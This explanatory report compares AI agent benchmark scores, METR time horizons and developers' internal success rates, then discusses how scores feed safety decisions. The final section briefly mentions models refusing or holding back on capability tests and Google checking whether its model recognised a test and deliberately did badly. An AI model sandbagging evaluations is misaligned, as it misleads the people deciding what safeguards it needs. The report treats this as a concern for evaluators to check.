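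Some benchmark developers now grade whether a project would accept a code change. According to AI Beat (2026), Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 with tasks from more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours on them. The maintainers also wrote the rubrics, which cover such things as whether the change works and protects existing features. This should bring the score closer to what a project would accept, but it takes much more work than reusing a project's existing tests.

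### How often do agents succeed inside OpenAI?

Maintainers' reviews use realistic standards, but the tasks still come from a benchmark. OpenAI has measured success on the tasks its own researchers give to agents (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). An automated classifier looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by the estimated time a person would need.

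OpenAI published a follow-up on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the follow-up's success rates for March and October, which are the shares of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of the table apply METR's formula to these rates, using the logarithmic midpoint of each group's range as the length of all its tasks, such as 2.8 hours for the first group.

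| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough estimates because each comes from only two numbers. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

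The success rate roughly doubled in seven months, but the tasks also changed. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. A researcher who learns which jobs an agent can do will get a higher success rate from the same agent. Researchers can also lower the success rate by giving a better model harder work.

An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A team that mostly does complex inference coding would learn little from the average.

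In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the goal concerns what the system can do, not how often it succeeds.

Agents can be useful even if they fail more often than they succeed. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their average daily peak. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Some interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". Opinions like these don't show how much work the agents save. METR found in 2025 that AI tools slowed down open-source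 developers at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified.

### Are METR's horizons too long for real work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the charts are wrong by a wide margin. It compares time horizons at an 80% success rate from two sources. The first is an extrapolation of METR's measurements, which converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combination of results from many benchmarks, into an estimated METR horizon. The second is internal data from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

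For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizon for the best model on September 1 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so it is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's data.

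The extrapolation may explain why Naam's largest factors are so large, but a factor of about 40 remains without it. METR has not measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. However, according to reports on METR's November update, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as it did in METR's original study, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, which is 40 times as long as 12 minutes.

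The choice of 80% makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the figures are 40 hours and the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, a factor of about 18. One reason for the difference is that some real tasks may be impossible, while METR's tasks are meant to be solvable. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows.

Even a few impossible tasks greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, although the agent is as capable as before. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of its tasks become impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to about five minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 80 minutes.

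The two sources also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take. If those estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's code, they will be shorter than METR's times for the same work. If a newcomer would need four times as long, for example, OpenAI's 12 minutes would become 48 on METR's scale, and the factor of 33 would shrink to about eight.

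Human help also makes the October rate harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If the October rate excludes such tasks, the overall success rate, with or without help, could be much higher than 35%. Excluding them would make the figure more comparable with METR's, because METR's agents also work alone. But it could also leave out tasks the agent might have finished alone, since some people step in because they have changed their minds or want to save time.

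Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts. This argument also depends heavily on the success rate used. In the table above, the 80% horizon barely changes between March and October, but the 50% horizon more than doubles. Its doubling time is about five months, which is moderately slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new tasks. The changing mix of tasks could account for the difference in either direction.

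Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may not be the best basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks are impossible. The second objection is hard to check. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But this figure can't be converted into a horizon, because "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and because the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI.

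Naam is right that a METR horizon of a week doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with a week of ordinary work, and METR says much the same about its own measure. The factors of 33 and 41 are less reliable, because they combine a real difference in performance with differences in the tasks, the human times and the treatment of impossible requests. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

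### Do rankings carry over?

A company that only wants to choose the best agent could use a benchmark that overstates how much work agents can do, as long as the benchmark ranks them in the right order. But rankings can change a lot even between two benchmarks of long technical tasks.

Grok 4.5 came first of 17 models on the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, but seventh of eight by mean score on SRE-Bench. The two benchmarks tested different sets of models, so stronger competition could explain some of the drop. However, both included GPT-5.5, which finished behind Grok 4.5 on the first benchmark and well ahead of it on the second.

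Several differences between the tests could explain this:

| | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | SRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Varied command-line tasks, including games | Reverse engineering of compiled programs |
| Time limit | 90 minutes per task | Six hours and 500 steps per binary |
| Attempts | One per task | One per binary, on many builds of 19 programs |
| Refusals and context overflows | Not a separate category in the results | Excluded from the mean score |

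The time limit may have helped Grok 4.5 on the first benchmark. Most runs lasted nearly the full 90 minutes, so a model that works quickly could get further than a better but slower one. With six hours per binary, speed matters less. The harness may matter too, since the two models on WeaveBench swapped ranks when their harnesses changed.

Context limits and refusals probably aren't the main reason Grok 4.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on SRE-Bench. They could have caused some of Grok 4.5's 44 ungraded runs, but the mean score excludes those runs. To match GPT-5.5's total, Grok 4.5 would have needed to average 3.8 out of six points on the ungraded runs, more than eight times its average on the graded ones. A long history could still have made the graded runs worse without overflowing the context window.

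A weakness in binary analysis is the most likely explanation. Grok 4.5 scored zero on 73% of its graded binaries, and a slightly unsuitable harness alone would be unlikely to cause that. Its first place on the other benchmark is far from certain and could be partly due to chance. It passed 13 of 46 single runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 41% for its pass rate.

Benchmarks from the same field can rank models differently. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI, 166 to 164, but trails it on the software engineering version of the index, 164 to 167. Yet GPT-6 Astra did far better than Fable 5.1 on SRE-Bench, which also requires a close understanding of software. A security team that chose its model by the software engineering index would therefore have picked the weaker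 one for analysing binaries.

### How do developers use scores in safety decisions?

AI developers also use these tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability. For example, an agent that can't finish short, well-defined research tasks probably can't run a whole research programme. This argument works only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model neither refused the tasks nor held back.

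One risk METR assesses is that a model could make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, or cause a similarly rapid acceleration. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, the upper limit of the model's time horizon was just under six hours. As well as the test results, METR considered the model's written reasoning and information from OpenAI about how it had trained the model and what it expected the model to be able to do. METR said it couldn't rule out a sudden break from the trend, for example because of a new algorithm.

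A benchmark stops being useful for checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold when models can do most of its tasks. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours. METR's upper limit of six hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would show that the model was well short of this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it couldn't show whether that model had reached 40 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

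Harder tasks would solve this problem for a while, but timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job.

Developers have started to look at real work as well as benchmark scores. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the overall risks from automated AI research as well as specific capabilities. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. For chemical and biological risks, the report also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

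This kind of evidence is still informative after a benchmark saturates, but outsiders can't easily check it. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment of the company. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not mean faster progress on research with vaguer goals.

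A developer needs much less evidence to add safeguards than to decide that a model is safe without them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, but it restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. About 85% of that computing power went to other models, so the decision slowed work on Astra but hardly reduced the total computing power used.

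Because benchmarks differ from real work, a safety test can overstate or understate a model's danger. If agents do worse on messy everyday tasks than on a benchmark, the score overstates the danger. But most benchmarks test an agent working alone, and OpenAI's researchers often stepped in to help their agents finish longer tasks. Someone misusing a model could also step in, and might succeed at work the agent failed alone.
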